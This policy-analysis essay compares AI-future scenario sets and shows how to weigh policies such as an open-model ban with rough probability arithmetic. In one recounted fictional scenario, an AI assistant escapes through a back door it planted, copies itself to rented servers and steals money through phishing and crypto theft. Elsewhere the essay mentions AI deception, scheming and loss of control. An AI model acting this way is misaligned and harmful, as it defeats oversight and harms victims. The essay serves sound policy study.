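| Take-off: AI rapidly improves itself | The cognitive revolution / Loss of control | Whether the AI systems only pretended to serve people |

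In Özcan and colleagues' scenarios, government choices determine which ending Big AI and Arms race reach, and help determine which one Diplomacy reaches. Government choices don't separate the endings of Plateau or Take-off. They also help create the Diplomacy and Arms race worlds. Barnett and Scher instead vary the government's strategy while assuming throughout that alignment is hard. A reader who disagrees with that assumption has to redo Barnett and Scher's ratings, but can find worlds with easier and harder alignment in Özcan and colleagues' set.

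### From a rogue assistant to two endings

In Diplomacy, a fictional American company called FrontierAI builds an AI assistant, Nova. A US government testing centre first asks for a delay, then approves a gradual release in September 2027. Later that year, a user tells Nova to make quick profits. Nova escapes through a back door it had earlier put into the company's systems and copies itself to rented servers. It makes about $140,000, mainly through phishing and theft from cryptocurrency wallets, before the company and US Cyber Command shut it down.

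The US President asks American companies to pause new deployments. At a summit in early 2028, governments agree to pool money for alignment research, and development then resumes. In February 2029 another company, EthosAI, announces that it can't make its newest model safe to release. It asks the US and China to ban models above a certain capability level, even for use inside companies.

Both leaders refuse to stop development at home because each fears the other will pull ahead. Instead, they agree to stop companies from releasing more capable models to the public, to protect data centres better and to ban the largest open models, which anyone can download and modify. Both endings start from this compromise, so neither shows what would happen if the leaders accepted EthosAI's proposal, the option closest to Barnett and Scher's halt.

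In Licensed utopia, researchers soon make AI systems harder to misuse, and the two governments allow limited use in secure data centres. In October 2029 FrontierAI finds a way to detect whether a system is being deceptive, and about six months later researchers announce a general solution to AI scheming. A year of negotiation then produces a treaty that requires companies to obtain licences, accept inspections and pay a 25 per cent tax on AI. Member countries can raise the capability limit by supermajority vote, and first do so in September 2032. Global growth reaches 7 per cent a year, but a few licensed companies become very powerful.

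In Unstable pause, companies switch to systems that no longer reason in readable language, which makes deception harder to find. Limits on release keep outside researchers from studying the newest models, and the US government hesitates to give even trusted scientists access. Talks about a wider pause stall because neither the US nor China can be sure of detecting secret chips or data centres. In July 2031 FrontierAI's chief executive urges a new President to loosen the rules. The President approves a twelve-month trial of AI researchers in classified facilities, and China does the same within days. Both governments call the trials confidence-building measures, but their generals treat them as a race.

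The two governments reach the same agreement in both endings, so the agreement can't explain why the endings differ. In Licensed utopia, success in alignment research comes first and makes the treaty workable. Barnett and Scher argue that today's methods can't reliably distinguish safe AI development from dangerous development, so governments couldn't ban only the dangerous kind. FrontierAI's method for detecting deception removes much of that difficulty. But Unstable pause changes both the research results and the government's openness to outside scientists, so readers can't tell how much it would have helped to give those scientists more access.

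### Testing a policy across the set

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios*, prepared for British policymakers, presents its own scenarios as tools for testing and developing policy. A policymaker can use Özcan and colleagues' set in the same way. Suppose the policy is an early ban on releasing the most powerful open models. The stories suggest these effects:

| Scenario | Likely effect of the ban |
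|---|---|
| Plateau | Prevents a wave of cyberattacks in one ending, but could take cheap, useful tools away from people in the other |
| Big AI | Strengthens the dominant American companies |
| Diplomacy | Makes it harder for terrorists to get dangerous models |
| Arms race | Changes little, because both countries already keep their best models secret |
| Take-off | Could prevent an attempted biological attack, but only if it also binds the Chinese company whose model the terrorists use |

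This exercise can improve the ban without anyone having to say which future is most likely. It shows that China's participation matters, that governments may need stronger competition rules to limit the dominant companies' power, and that acting early is valuable. In Decentralised mayhem, governments pass a ban only after an unsafe model is on the internet, where nobody can withdraw it.

The ban is harder to decide on, because it helps in some futures and does harm in others. Suppose the only possible futures are the two endings of Plateau, and that the ban does 4 units of good in Decentralised mayhem and 1 unit of harm in A bright winter. The ban is then worth adopting if the chance of Decentralised mayhem is above 20 per cent, the point at which the expected good and harm are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). The policymaker only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below 20 per cent.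 But the stories don't give the probability or the sizes of the benefit and harm.

### What needs probabilities

The way the team chose the ten endings doesn't justify giving each a 10 per cent chance. For example, it left out worlds with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse because it thought misuse mattered more for policy, though it said such worlds weren't unlikely. Treating the endings as equally likely would therefore exaggerate the danger of open models.

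Events can also make a scenario less likely. In Plateau, progress has largely stalled by late 2026 and reliable autonomous systems remain out of reach. GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability is a good reason to consider that scenario less likely, but the set doesn't assign probabilities, so each reader has to judge how much less.

The futures in a set may also overlap. Barnett and Scher expect the actual future to be a mix of their trajectories, and the Government Office for Science makes the same point about its scenarios. For example, the US could run a National Project while China threatened to sabotage it. To calculate an overall risk, a modeller would first have to redefine the futures so that exactly one of them happens, then give each a probability and a risk of catastrophe.

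The value of making a halt more likely depends on which scenario becomes less likely as a result. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent under Light-Touch, 30 per cent under Threat of Sabotage and 10 per cent under a halt. A diplomatic programme that raises the chance of a halt by 5 percentage points lowers the overall risk by 2 points if it takes those points from Light-Touch, but by only 1 point if it takes them from Threat of Sabotage.

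Some policies make two different scenarios more likely. Barnett and Scher note that bringing American AI projects together could make a later halt easier, because fewer developers would have to agree, but it is also a step towards a National Project. If this policy shifts 5 points of probability from Light-Touch to a halt and 10 points from Light-Touch to a National Project, the overall risk falls by 1 point. If it shifts 25 points to a National Project instead of 10, the overall risk rises by half a point.
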